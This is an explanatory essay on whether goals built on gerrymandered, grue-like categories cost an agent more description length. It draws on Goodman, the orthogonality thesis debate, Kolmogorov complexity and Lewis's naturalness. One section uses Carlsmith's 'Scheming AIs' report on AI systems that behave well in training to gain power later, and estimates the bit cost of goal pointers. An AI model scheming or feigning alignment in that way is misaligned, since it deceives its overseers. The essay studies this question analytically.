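# The description-length cost of goals defined over gerrymandered or grue-like categories

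## Grue-like goals and the claim that intelligence can serve any goal

A gerrymandered goal targets a category whose members share no feature useful for prediction or explanation. An agent might want gems that are green until some arbitrary date and blue afterwards, or want good harvests only in villages on odd-numbered roads. The name comes from electoral politics, where a party gerrymanders a district by drawing its boundary around convenient voters instead of around a town or valley.

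Several philosophers and AI theorists hold that an agent of any degree of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. Without qualification, this claim suggests that a strange goal requires no more of an agent than an ordinary one. If gerrymandered goals require more memory, attention to detail or computing time, those demands may affect which goals capable agents come to hold.

### Grue and bleen

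Philosophers first took up such categories as a problem about evidence. In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he defined a thing as grue, relative to some future time t, if it is either "examined before t and green" or "not so examined and blue". The related word "bleen" swaps the two colours. A thing doesn't have to change colour to be grue. An emerald examined before t is always grue even if it stays green for ever, as is a blue sapphire that nobody examines until later.

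Goodman's problem was about prediction. Every emerald examined before t was green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations give different predictions for the first emerald examined after t. Goodman answered the objection that grue is an artificial compound with a hidden date by pointing out that, for a speaker who grew up with grue and bleen as basic words, "green" is the word with the hidden date, since it means grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The length of a definition likewise depends on the language one starts from.

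The blog post *proving grues temporality* (2008) grants that either pair of words could be basic but still calls grue "a temporally gerrymandered property". It argues this with a thought experiment in which a grue-speaker examines an emerald in perfect light for as long as he likes. He sees the stone as well as anyone, but he cannot name its colour until he asks a question about time.

### Two gem collectors

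For goals, a simpler dated version of the word is easier to handle. Forget who examined what: a gem is grue at a given moment if it is green and the moment falls before t, or if it is blue and the moment falls at t or later. Now imagine two agents. The green-gem agent wants green gems in its vault. The grue-gem agent wants green gems in its vault until t and blue gems from then on, and does not mind whether it gets them by swapping stones or by dyeing them. If G(s) and B(s) are the numbers of green and blue gems in the vault on day s, their goals are:

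- Green-gem agent: the sum of G(s) over all days.
- Grue-gem agent: the sum of G(s) over the days before t, plus the sum of B(s) over the days from t onwards.

Each line is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible course of events, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. Each also expresses a final goal, something the agent wants for its own sake. Both agents have use for money and mining rights, but only as means to their goals. The two vaults might look alike for years, although a grue-gem agent that plans ahead will start buying sapphires while they are cheap.

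To plan, an agent needs a world model, which is an internal representation of how things are and what its actions would bring about. The objects, properties and categories in which a world model is expressed are its ontology. The two collectors can share one world model that includes gems, colours, prices and a calendar. The grue-gem agent need not believe anything odd about emeralds. It knows that they stay green after t, which makes its goal harder to achieve. Goodman's puzzle is about prediction, and someone who expects unexamined emeralds to turn up blue will predict wrongly. The grue-gem agent only wants blue stones after t, and it can want them without making any false predictions.

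The two agents' instructions differ in length. The description length of something is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, in its shortest statement in a given language. In a language with short words for green, blue and calendar dates, the grue-gem goal takes more bits because its statement must include a second colour, a date and a switch between the colours. Both goals are easy to write down, but only the grue-gem goal is grue-like, because it switches between ordinary categories at an arbitrary line.

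### The orthogonality thesis

Discussions of whether a highly intelligent agent could hold a goal like the grue-gem goal usually start from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". The reasoning is that a search for effective plans can serve any goal. His examples are agents that count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or fill the future with paperclips.

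Bostrom also discusses an older example of a preference that depends on the date. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hedonist with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference", who cares about pain in the normal way except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since his argument requires only that such a man could predict and plan impeccably. The same argument can be made for the grue-gem agent.

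Bostrom qualifies the claim that intelligence can serve any goal. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations, and an agent may need processing power before a set of motivations can guide its decisions. He adds that an agent has reason to delete part of its utility function if keeping that part takes a lot of resources relative to the chance that it will ever make a difference. These are brief remarks in a paper about other things, but in them Bostrom concedes that a goal's complexity can be a disadvantage to the agent that has it.

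*Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum wiki by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, formulates the claim more sharply by separating a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, at least one of the agents that could be designed would pursue it. The strong form is that there is "no extra difficulty or complication in the existence of an intelligent agent" with a given goal, beyond "the computational tractability of that goal". Such an agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient".

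Yudkowsky tests the strong form of the claim by imagining that aliens credibly offer people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to eat and harvest food along the way. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same factual questions about which policy yields how many paperclips, so it should be able to do at least as well. If a bribe wouldn't help people achieve a goal, such as one about the cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state, Yudkowsky doesn't claim that an agent with that goal could achieve it either.

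In the grue-gem version of this test, the aliens pay a jeweller for green gems before t and blue gems afterwards. The jeweller reads the contract, notes the date and switches when it comes. Any extra difficulty the switch causes is the same for the paid jeweller and for an agent that wants grue gems for their own sake. Strong orthogonality compares wanting a goal with being paid to pursue it, not one goal with another. One can therefore fully accept it and still think that grue gems are harder to want than green ones. Refuting it would require a difficulty that affects an agent that wants grue gems but not one that is only paid for them.

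Yudkowsky says it would count against the thesis if an agent had special difficulty ensuring that it kept pursuing some goal, or designing successors that shared it. He deliberately excludes such problems from his definition of tractability, which covers only the search for actions that achieve the goal in the outside world. The bits needed to write the goal down don't fit neatly into either category. They look more like a requirement of the goal than a defect of the agent, though, because the jeweller has to store the contract too.

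Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended a narrower version of the thesis at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, where he writes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as a desire to be much less efficient, because an agent with that desire would not stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes the agent twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. He defends the remaining claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goals, provided that the goals are "of feasible complexity" and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

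The grue-gem goal easily passes this filter, because the date in its definition takes little space to store. Still, Armstrong's restriction makes a goal's size, and the time it takes to consult, legitimate considerations. A goal that is too large or too slow to consult can prevent an agent from existing, and a smaller burden of the same kind might still affect how often such agents appear.

### Existence, complication and likelihood

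Much of the argument about orthogonality comes from confusing three claims. The first is that an agent with a given goal *can exist*. The second is that it need be *no more complicated* than other agents. The third is that such agents are *likely to arise* from whatever process produces agents, whether that is evolution, training or deliberate design.

Yudkowsky's most general argument for orthogonality supports a claim of existence, which a single instance is enough to prove. If a million bits specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, and the statement "some mind has property P" has that many chances to be true. This doesn't show how common such minds are. One of the possible sequences of a million coin tosses is all heads, but it is extremely unlikely to come up. To get from existence to likelihood, one has to know how the process selects from the space of possible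 minds, and that process might be sensitive to complexity.

The main proponents acknowledge this limit. Yudkowsky describes orthogonality as a claim that "there exists at least one possible agent", and denies that it holds for every architecture or every way of constructing agents. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns only logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal "would be practically easy". Armstrong does not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense".

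Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, but two pages after stating it he refers to "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis". In statistics, independence would mean that knowing how intelligent an agent is gives no information about what it wants. That is a claim about how often agents have particular goals, and it doesn't follow from a thesis about possible agents. Bostrom also writes that "it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals", such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. If he is right, the content of a goal affects what gets built.

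After limiting his main claim to which agents can exist, Armstrong offers a "still weaker thesis" about the agents that people could build: that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". This could mean that very few pairings of intelligence and goal are impossible or, just as easily, that intelligence is poor evidence about goals. He argues only for the first. The abstract of an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, made the stronger claim that if humans can build human-level AIs at all, "we can build them with any goal". The published abstract narrows this to "an extremely broad spectrum" of goals. Even the earlier wording covers only what builders could do deliberately, and leaves open what they will get when they are aiming at something else.

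The clearest case is a change in how Yudkowsky's entry words the strong form. In older versions, he wrote that there is no extra difficulty "in creating" an intelligent agent "to pursue" a goal. A later revision, apparently from November 2023, changed this to no extra difficulty in "the existence of" an agent "that pursues" it. The two wordings mean much the same for an agent whose programmer types in the utility function. They differ for an agent that acquires its goals through training, because a goal that causes no difficulty once the agent has it may still be hard to instil.

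The older reading is still in use after the edit. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay of April 2026, states the strong form as "no special difficulty in building a superintelligence" with a bizarre motivation, even though it draws the distinction at issue, between what it calls "logical" and "empirical" orthogonality. It concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and disputes only that training, competition and self-modification would plausibly produce one.

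Critics can fail to address the claim that intelligence can serve any goal if they don't separate which agents are possible from which are likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that paperclip scenarios assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and treats this assumption as the thesis that an intelligent agent could "in theory" pursue any goal. It argues that evolved intelligence is laden with values from the start. That may well be true of evolved creatures, but it doesn't refute a thesis about all possible agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more careful, saying that an agent's high capability "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals", which leaves open how likely any given goal is.

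Geraschenko (2016) made an early complaint about this pattern in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on Yudkowsky's entry. He wrote that orthogonality tends to be "true-but-useless" when its proponents defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they apply it. He particularly distrusted the argument from the sheer number of possible minds, since there are infinitely many integers and yet none has two different prime factorisations. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the size argument only to loosen the intuition that AIs must want some particular thing, and that his case rests on stronger arguments, such as the reasons an agent has to preserve its present goals. Geraschenko is right that numbers alone prove little. But the argument that a grue-gem agent could exist doesn't depend on numbers, because the agent's utility function fits on one line and any planner that can pursue the green-gem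 goal could in principle use it. The reasonable doubts about grue-like goals concern how complicated and how likely they are.

### Three kinds of cost

A gerrymandered goal might burden an agent in three ways. It may take more bits to state, either from scratch or using the agent's existing world model (the second count is called conditional description length). It may require the agent to track extra distinctions to predict whether the goal will be met. And it may take more computation time to check whether an outcome satisfies the goal and to find actions that bring about such outcomes.

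## Why description length depends on the language, and which language is the agent's

The grue-gem goal takes more bits to describe than the green-gem goal in a language with words for green and blue, but Goodman's point about speakers who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" suggests that the order would reverse in their language. The claim that grue-like goals take more bits therefore means little unless something singles out one language as the right one for a given agent.

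### Kolmogorov complexity

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov made description length exact in the 1960s by treating a description as a computer program. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, illustrate the idea with two thousand-digit numbers. One consists entirely of 9s, and a short loop can print it. The other is random, so it has no pattern to exploit, and its shortest program has to contain more or less all of its digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

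K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program written in binary, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing U amounts to choosing a programming language. The definition extends to things other than strings. A goal, for example, can be measured by the length of the shortest program that takes a full course of events and returns its utility. The measure ignores how long the program runs. No algorithm can compute K for every string, but the length of any program that outputs the string is an upper limit.

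The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. If P and Q are two universal languages, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses a P program that reads and runs Q programs, called an interpreter for Q. Any Q program with this interpreter in front of it is a P program, so K_P(x) can exceed K_Q(x) by at most the interpreter's length. An interpreter for P written in Q gives the limit in the other direction. This translation constant depends on the two languages but not on x.

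But the constant can be very large. Rathmanner and Hutter note that any string, however complicated, has complexity 1 on a universal machine with that string built into its hardware. They call such machines a "philosophical nuisance" and suggest that a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They concede that there is no agreed reference machine, and that looking for the "most natural" one would be circular. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) ranks identifying natural machines as the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

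For the two gem collectors, the difference in description length is K(grue-gem goal) − K(green-gem goal). A change of language can shift each term by up to c, and therefore the difference by up to 2c. If the difference is smaller than that, the theorem doesn't settle which goal has the longer description. An interpreter for a real programming language can easily take thousands of bits, while a second colour and a date take far fewer.

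### Goodman's symmetry

Goodman's argument shows that the order of the two goals really can reverse. In the dated version of his words, a gem is bleen at a given moment if it is blue and the moment falls before t, or if it is green and the moment falls at t or later. Each pair of words can define the other:

| Colour | In terms of green and blue | In terms of grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| Green | green | grue before t, bleen from t onwards |
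| Blue | blue | bleen before t, grue from t onwards |
| Grue | green before t, blue from t onwards | grue |
| Bleen | blue before t, green from t onwards | bleen |

Now let R(s) and L(s) be the numbers of grue and bleen gems in the vault on day s. The same two agents have these utility functions:

- Grue-gem agent: the sum of R(s) over all days.
- Green-gem agent: the sum of R(s) over the days before t, plus the sum of L(s) over the days from t onwards.

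The green-gem agent's goal is now the one whose description includes a date and a switch. What each agent wants hasn't changed, and the logic of the definitions doesn't favour either column of the table.

The same trick works far beyond colours. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that one can gather all the assumptions of any theory into a new symbol, Ξ, and write the whole theory as Ξ = 0. Similarly, if Ξ stands for a utility function, even one with a million arbitrary exceptions, "maximise Ξ" states the goal in two words. If every vocabulary is acceptable, any goal can be as short as any other, and description length can't distinguish simple goals from complex ones. Using description length therefore requires either a reason to rule out certain vocabularies or an argument that the choice makes little difference.

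### Grue as a "small-n effect"

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the choice of language makes little difference for large problems. He separates the rate at which hypotheses get longer as a learning problem grows from the fixed overheads of a particular language. He measures a problem's size by n, the number of bits needed to specify one of the objects the hypotheses are about.

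Someone who has only the words grue and bleen needs a long phrase each time they say "green". Aaronson guesses that this might make their hypotheses about ten times longer. But they can define green and blue once and reuse the definitions, so the penalty is a fixed number of bits. Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect" because this penalty matters less as the hypotheses get longer.

He makes one exception, for languages that differ in expressive power. If one language allows expressions nested only two deep and another allows any depth, some hypotheses may be exponentially longer in the weaker language. He compares this to someone who has never learned about differential equations. To use Newton's mechanics, they would need a huge table of ready-made solutions, which would look as clumsy to them as Ptolemy's epicycles. They could not fix this by adding a definition, because their language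 cannot state it. Speakers of the green and grue languages can define each other's words in a line, so the exception does not apply to them.

Aaronson's argument does show that large differences in length between goals don't depend on vocabulary. Most goals that assign an arbitrary yes or no to each of a million villages take about a million bits to state in any language fixed in advance. But the grue-gem goal is longer than the green-gem goal by only about one definition, which is the amount Aaronson treats as negligible. An agent's goal is a single item of fixed size, so there is no growing n to make that constant unimportant. Aaronson concedes that in the original riddle the choice of basic words "could indeed matter" to someone who uses Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to predict the colour of emeralds.

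A defender of description length might reply that differences between languages disappear with enough evidence. This reply comes from Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives data a higher prior probability if short programs can produce it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) explains the reply and a problem with it. An endless run of zeros is simpler than ten zeros followed by ones on a "natural" machine, but more complex on a "gruesome" one. Two Solomonoff predictors that use these different machines may therefore disagree about the next digit after seeing the same ten zeros. But the invariance theorem ensures that neither predictor rules out anything the other considers possible, and a standard result in statistics then guarantees that their predictions will almost surely converge as the data accumulate.

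The Solomonoff prior cannot be computed, so an actual reasoner would have to use a computable approximation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that, for any computable predictor, a simple program can generate a sequence in which each new digit is one the predictor considered no more likely than not. The predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Two approximations can assign probability zero to different sequences, and then the guarantee of convergence no longer applies. Shared evidence may even drive them towards maximal disagreement. Neth concludes that one can have guaranteed convergence or computability, but not both. Even guaranteed convergence would come only in the long run, and would not show that green is the better prediction after some finite number of emeralds.

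The reply has a more basic flaw when applied to goals. Predictors converge because their observations correct them, but no observation of emeralds corrects what the grue-gem agent wants.

### Natural properties and eligible desires

Another way to break the symmetry is to say that some vocabularies match the structure of the world better than others. David Lewis held this view in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really are alike. Electric charge is perfectly natural, ordinary properties such as colours are less natural, and grue is less natural still.

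Lewis needed this distinction partly because his theory of scientific laws faced the Ξ problem. He took the laws of nature to be the regularities in the true system that best combines simplicity with informativeness. But if one may invent a predicate that applies to things only in worlds where a given system holds, a single short axiom can state that system. He therefore required the basic vocabulary of the axioms to refer only to perfectly natural properties.

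If this rule also applied to goals, a goal's length would not depend on anyone's choice of words. The green-gem goal would presumably be shorter than the grue one, since the obvious way to define grue in physical terms is to define green and blue and add a date. But "gem", "vault" and "green" would all need enormous definitions in terms of charge and mass, so the length would measure how far a goal is from fundamental physics. An agent that already has the concept of a gem doesn't have to store such a definition.

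Lewis also applied naturalness directly to desires. He asked what makes it true that someone has one set of beliefs and desires when a perverse set would fit their behaviour equally well. His answer was that a correct interpretation favours "eligible" contents, those that involve fairly natural properties. It will attribute to people a basic desire for long life, not one that becomes, in anyone born on a Monday, a desire to live for an even number of weeks.

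Lewis gives a similar answer to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Quaddition agrees with addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 if any of the numbers exceeds a certain bound. If a pupil has only done small sums, their answers fit both adding and quadding. Lewis says that the pupil intends to add, because cases of adding are all alike in a way that cases of quadding are not. He calls quadding "worse by a disjunction". The grue-gem goal is worse than the green-gem goal in the same way, but its disjunction uses a date instead of a bound on the numbers.

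In Lewis's view, naturalness is part of what makes a property the content of a thought. He denies that people just happen to be built to take an interest in natural properties. He also doesn't claim that quadding is harder to intend, or that a Monday-dependent desire strains the person who has it. He grants that a person could intend to quadd, but they would have to think or say something that rules out the ordinary interpretation, for instance by deciding to take up quadding tomorrow to tease the philosophers.

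This is a constitutive claim about what it is to have a desire, whereas a claim about cost would be a causal claim about what it takes to store a desire or act on it. The two gem collectors' utility functions are written out in full, and the date in the grue-gem agent's function already rules out the ordinary interpretation. Lewis's presumption matters more for an agent whose goal nobody can read and which has so far collected only green gems. It gives an interpreter a reason to say that this agent wants green gems, but it doesn't make a desire for grue gems any harder to store or act on.

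Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, gives naturalness an even smaller role in Lewis's theory, arguing that it is marginal. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. Her order would also make sense if she wanted a soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and believed that this was how to get one. Schwarz doubts that interpreters need objective naturalness to reject this interpretation, because they already assume that other people want roughly what people usually want. They need that assumption anyway to avoid attributing to Mary a basic desire for a saucer of mud, since mud is hardly less natural than soup. But an assumption about what people usually want is no guide to the desires of very different minds. Schwarz adds that a subjective or language-relative kind of naturalness might take the place of objective naturalness.

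In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson reads Lewis as holding that naturalness affects meaning indirectly, by affecting which beliefs are reasonable. Reasonableness then affects which beliefs a charitable interpreter attributes to people, and those beliefs affect what their words mean. Weatherson therefore distinguishes metaphysical naturalness, which concerns objective similarity and fundamental laws, from epistemic naturalness, which concerns what one may reasonably infer about unobserved cases. Colours, for example, play little part in fundamental physics, but people easily and reasonably generalise about them. He argues that Lewis's theory of meaning needs the epistemic kind, and he allows that this kind may depend on how people actually generalise. If he is right, green is a better category than grue in this context because it is more useful for prediction,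 a standard that applies to any agent that has to predict things.

### The agent's own world model

The remaining option is to measure a goal's description length in the language of the agent's own world model. An agent that relies on its model to make predictions is less free than a logician to choose its categories, though the problem could return if the model had grue and bleen as its basic words.

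A capable agent that plans beyond t must expect emeralds to stay green, and its model must represent this somehow. Goodman's question about what justifies that expectation can stay open here, because the issue is what a model looks like once it predicts correctly.

Suppose, then, that an accurate model has grue and bleen as its only basic colour words. Its laws would have to look like this:

- Emeralds are grue before t and bleen from t onwards.
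- Light with a wavelength of 530 nanometres looks grue before t and bleen from t onwards.
- Stones keep their colour if nobody treats them, except at t, when every grue stone becomes bleen and every bleen stone becomes grue.

The last law describes a worldwide change, even though no pigment, wavelength of light or anything else physical changes. The model needs a similar dated clause for leaves, paints, traffic lights and everything else that is green or blue. If N laws mention these colours and each clause takes d bits, the clauses take N × d bits in total.

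Alternatively, the model can define green and blue once, for about 2d bits, and use the new words in every law. With a thousand such laws, this reduces the overhead by a factor of about five hundred. The model then needs grue and bleen only to define green and blue. Aaronson describes a similar case, in which a programmer's language has no multiplication but has the function 17x − y − x² + 2xy. The programmer would either switch languages or use this function to define multiplication and never think about the function again.

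An agent that kept grue as an unused basic word could still state the grue-gem goal briefly. The argument therefore requires some pressure to keep the agent's model small, such as limited memory or a learning process that favours compact models. Under such pressure, words that don't improve its predictions tend to disappear, and the model ends up with green and blue as its working vocabulary, whatever it started with.

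Scorzato offers another reason to expect this, based on measurement. He assumes that a single direct measurement always gives one unbroken range of values, such as 20 degrees plus or minus one. Suppose an agent with a slightly uncertain clock looks at an emerald at a time very close to t. In terms of colour and time, its reading is a single region, green at about t. In terms of grue and bleen, the reading splits into two regions, because the stone is grue if the agent looked just before t and bleen if it looked just after. To get a single region again, the agent has to accept a less accurate reading or add a new measurable quantity to its theory. Scorzato concludes that a theory with grue and bleen as its directly measured quantities is either less accurate or more complex than the ordinary theory.

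His argument depends on his assumption about direct measurement, and for gems that switch by date, the split occurs only within the clock's margin of error. But it does show a physical difference between the two vocabularies, since an agent with a colour sensor also needs a clock to detect grue.

Some categories that switch at a date are useful for prediction. The category "cash that French shops accept" covered francs until early 2002 and has covered euros since. It resembles grue, but anyone who wants to predict what French shoppers carry in their wallets needs it, so a good model will include it. Similarly, if enough people began to collect grue gems, an agent that traded in gems would need a concept of grue to predict prices, and grue would no longer be gerrymandered for that agent.

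### Conditional description length

To measure a goal in the language of an agent's world model, one counts only the bits that the model doesn't already supply. Rathmanner and Hutter define the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of x given y as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as an extra input:

K(x | y) = min { length(p) : U(y, p) = x }

Suppose an image takes about a million bits to describe. A sequence that repeats this image forever also takes about a million bits to describe from scratch, but someone who already has one copy needs only a short instruction to keep repeating it. Extra input never makes the shortest description longer by more than a small constant, because a program can ignore it.

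The conditional description length of a goal g, given a world model m, is K(g | m), where m includes the agent's concepts and the laws that connect them. The description of the green-gem goal needs a reference to the model's concept of green gems and an instruction to add up their number over all days. The description of the grue-gem goal needs references to green gems, blue gems and a date, and an instruction to switch from one colour to the other on that date. Neither description has to define a gem, a colour or a calendar, because the agent needs those concepts to make predictions anyway.

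This measure still depends on the machine U that reads the model. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that the choice of machine affects predictions less when the predictor starts with more background knowledge. A rich world model has a similar effect here. If the model already contains a concept of green, a machine whose basic terms are grue and bleen can use that concept instead of constructing it. But one could still design a machine with a built-in shortcut for grue, so the measure assumes that the agent reads its own model without one. The exact value cannot be computed in general, so any figure for a real goal is an estimate.

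The measure also depends on the model. Two accurate models may divide the world differently, and whether learners arrive at similar categories is an empirical question. A jeweller who has worked for grue-gem collectors for years can state the collectors' goal in fewer bits than a newcomer to the trade can. So if an agent learns a new concept or loses an old one, the conditional description length of a goal can change even though the goal stays the same.

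## How many extra bits a gerrymandered goal takes when the world model is given

If a world model already contains gems, green, blue and a calendar, the grue-gem goal differs from the green-gem goal only by an extra reference to blue, a date and an instruction to switch. The case for calling this difference negligible rests mostly on comparing the number of extra bits with the memory of a large AI model. Much of this arithmetic comes from *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems might behave well in training only to gain power later.

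### An agent in three parts

Carlsmith works with a simplified picture of an agent that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger set out in 2022. Besides its world model, the agent has an optimiser, which searches for actions with high-scoring results, and a goal, which determines the scores. If these parts have nothing in common, the complexity of the whole agent is roughly a sum:

complexity of agent ≈ complexity of world model + complexity of optimiser + complexity of goal

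Hubinger measures an agent's complexity by the length of the code needed to rewrite it as an ordinary program. He compares agents that have the same world model and the same optimiser, so any difference in complexity must come from the goal. The two gem collectors share both, so a programmer could turn one into the other by editing the line that contains the utility function.

The line that states the goal can be short because it can use a pointer to a concept already in the world model instead of defining that concept, much as a shelf mark identifies a library book without reprinting it. In Carlsmith's version, the goal amounts to "go for that", where "that" is the pointer.

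Carlsmith prefers to count parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network, instead of lines of code. Training has a limited number of parameters to work with, and counting them avoids having to choose a programming language. His reference point is a model with a trillion parameters, which is a realistic size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested downloadable models with up to 1.6 trillion.

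### From a million parameters to fifty bits

In his first estimate, Carlsmith ignores pointers and puts an upper bound on the parameters a full copy of a concept could take. Suppose that a trillion-parameter model devotes at most 1 per cent of its capacity to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 of them. Those concepts then share at most 10 billion parameters, which leaves at most about a million for each. An agent whose goal did not use the concept of honesty would save at most a millionth of the model's parameters.

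But the agent has to understand honesty anyway, if only to predict what honest people will do, so its goal needs only enough extra bits to point to a concept it already has. In his second estimate, Carlsmith supposes that the world model contains 2^50 concepts, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Each concept can then have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient system of pointers needs no more than 50 bits on average. Allowing one parameter per bit, he gets 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Because this figure is so small, he doubts that a preference for simple goals would do much to steer training towards deceptive agents.

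One parameter per bit is a cautious rate. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language models on data that included random strings, which a model can only memorise. The models' capacity levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 50-bit pointer takes up about 14 parameters.

### The price of a date, a list and an arbitrary subset

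Carlsmith's estimates are for goals that point to a single concept. The same method works for gerrymandered goals, which need several pointers, or one pointer plus a dividing line.

A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, fewer than 2^32 (about 4.3 billion), so 32 bits are enough to specify any one of them. It has only 100 New Year's Days, so specifying a switch at the start of a year takes about 7 bits, plus a few to record that the number refers to a year. Language models store many facts of this size. Li estimates that storing the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits, once a model has narrowed it down to roughly 500 plausible years.

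The number of extra bits depends on how complex the switch date is, not how far away it is. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, illustrates this with an observer whose record of the past grows by one bit at each step, so that its length works as a clock. One test answers "yes" whenever the latest bit is 1. A second test gives the same answer until the record reaches length N, and the opposite answer from then on. Müller compares the first test to green and the second to grue. The second takes longer to describe because its description has to include N, and he chooses an N with high Kolmogorov complexity.

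Most whole numbers n take about log₂ n bits to describe, but Müller notes that some astronomically large ones, such as a one followed by a thousand zeros, take very few. A grue-gem agent that switches at the start of the year 3000 can therefore have a shorter goal description than one that switches at 4:17:09 p.m. on a particular day next spring.

The table gives the totals for several goals, using Carlsmith's 2^50 concepts. The totals exclude the short instructions to add things up or to switch. The last column compares each total with the memory needed to store a trillion 16-bit parameters, which is 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes.

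| Goal | How the bits add up | Total bits | Share of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept, such as green gems | 50 | 50 | 1 part in 320 billion |
| Two concepts, with a switch on some New Year's Day within a century | 50 + 50 + 7 | 107 | 1 part in 150 billion |
| Two concepts, with a switch at an arbitrary second within a century | 50 + 50 + 32 | 132 | 1 part in 120 billion |
| A list of ten unrelated concepts | 10 × 50, or 22 fewer if their order is irrelevant | 478 to 500 | about 1 part in 32 billion |
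| Good harvests in an arbitrary selection from a million villages | 1 per village | 1 million | 1 part in 16 million |
| An arbitrary subset of all 2^50 concepts | 1 per concept | 1.1 quadrillion | 70 times the whole |

Ten concepts can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders. If the order doesn't matter, a good code need not distinguish between them, which saves 22 bits.

By this count, the grue-gem goal takes 57 to 82 bits more than the green-gem goal, which is probably an overestimate. Once green is specified, blue can be picked out from a dozen or so basic colours using 4 bits, instead of the 50 needed to pick it out from all 2^50 concepts. This reduces the difference to between 11 and 36 bits. Even a goal that listed a billion unrelated concepts would take 50 billion bits, only about 0.3 per cent of the memory.

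These percentages show whether an agent has room for a goal, but they aren't enough to tell how likely training is to produce it. That likelihood might depend on the number of extra bits rather than their share of the total.

### Why almost all goals are too long to state

The goal in the last row would not fit in the model's parameters. At the measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, storing its 1.1 quadrillion bits would take about 310 models with a trillion parameters each. But that many bits is about 140 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard disks, so an agent with external storage could still have such a goal.

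Other goals take too many bits for any physical agent to store. If an outcome consists of 300 separate yes-or-no facts, there are 2^300 possible outcomes, or about 10^90. An arbitrary assignment of good or bad to each outcome would take one bit per outcome to specify, while the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms.

Nearly all mathematically possible goals are arbitrary in this way. With n items, there are 2^n possible goals, because each item can be either wanted or unwanted. There are only 2^b − 1 binary strings shorter than b bits, and each can describe at most one goal. So the proportion of goals with a description shorter than b bits is less than 2^b / 2^n. With 20 items, for example, there are 1,048,576 possible goals but only 1,023 strings shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one goal in a thousand can be described in less than half the 20 bits it takes to mark every item.

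With 2^50 items, fewer than 1 in 2^(1.1 quadrillion) goals would fit in 16 trillion bits. The argument still holds if the language or the world model changes, because either change affects which goals have short descriptions, but not how many short descriptions there are.

A typical goal, in the mathematical sense, is like one made by tossing a coin for each item. Müller notes that a list of such tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself.

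The goals that people discuss take far fewer bits. A full page of text has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits in a standard encoding, so any goal that someone can explain in a page takes at most about that many bits for an agent that understands the language. Someone who talked at 150 words a minute for sixteen hours a day over eighty years would produce about 200 billion bits of text, little more than 1 per cent of the trillion-parameter model's memory.

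Counting sand, making paperclips and collecting grue gems are therefore all extremely unusual goals, in that they have short descriptions. The count also shows that Stuart Armstrong's restriction of the orthogonality thesis to goals "of feasible complexity" excludes almost every possible goal, but hardly any that a person could put into words.

### Whether goals have a separate place

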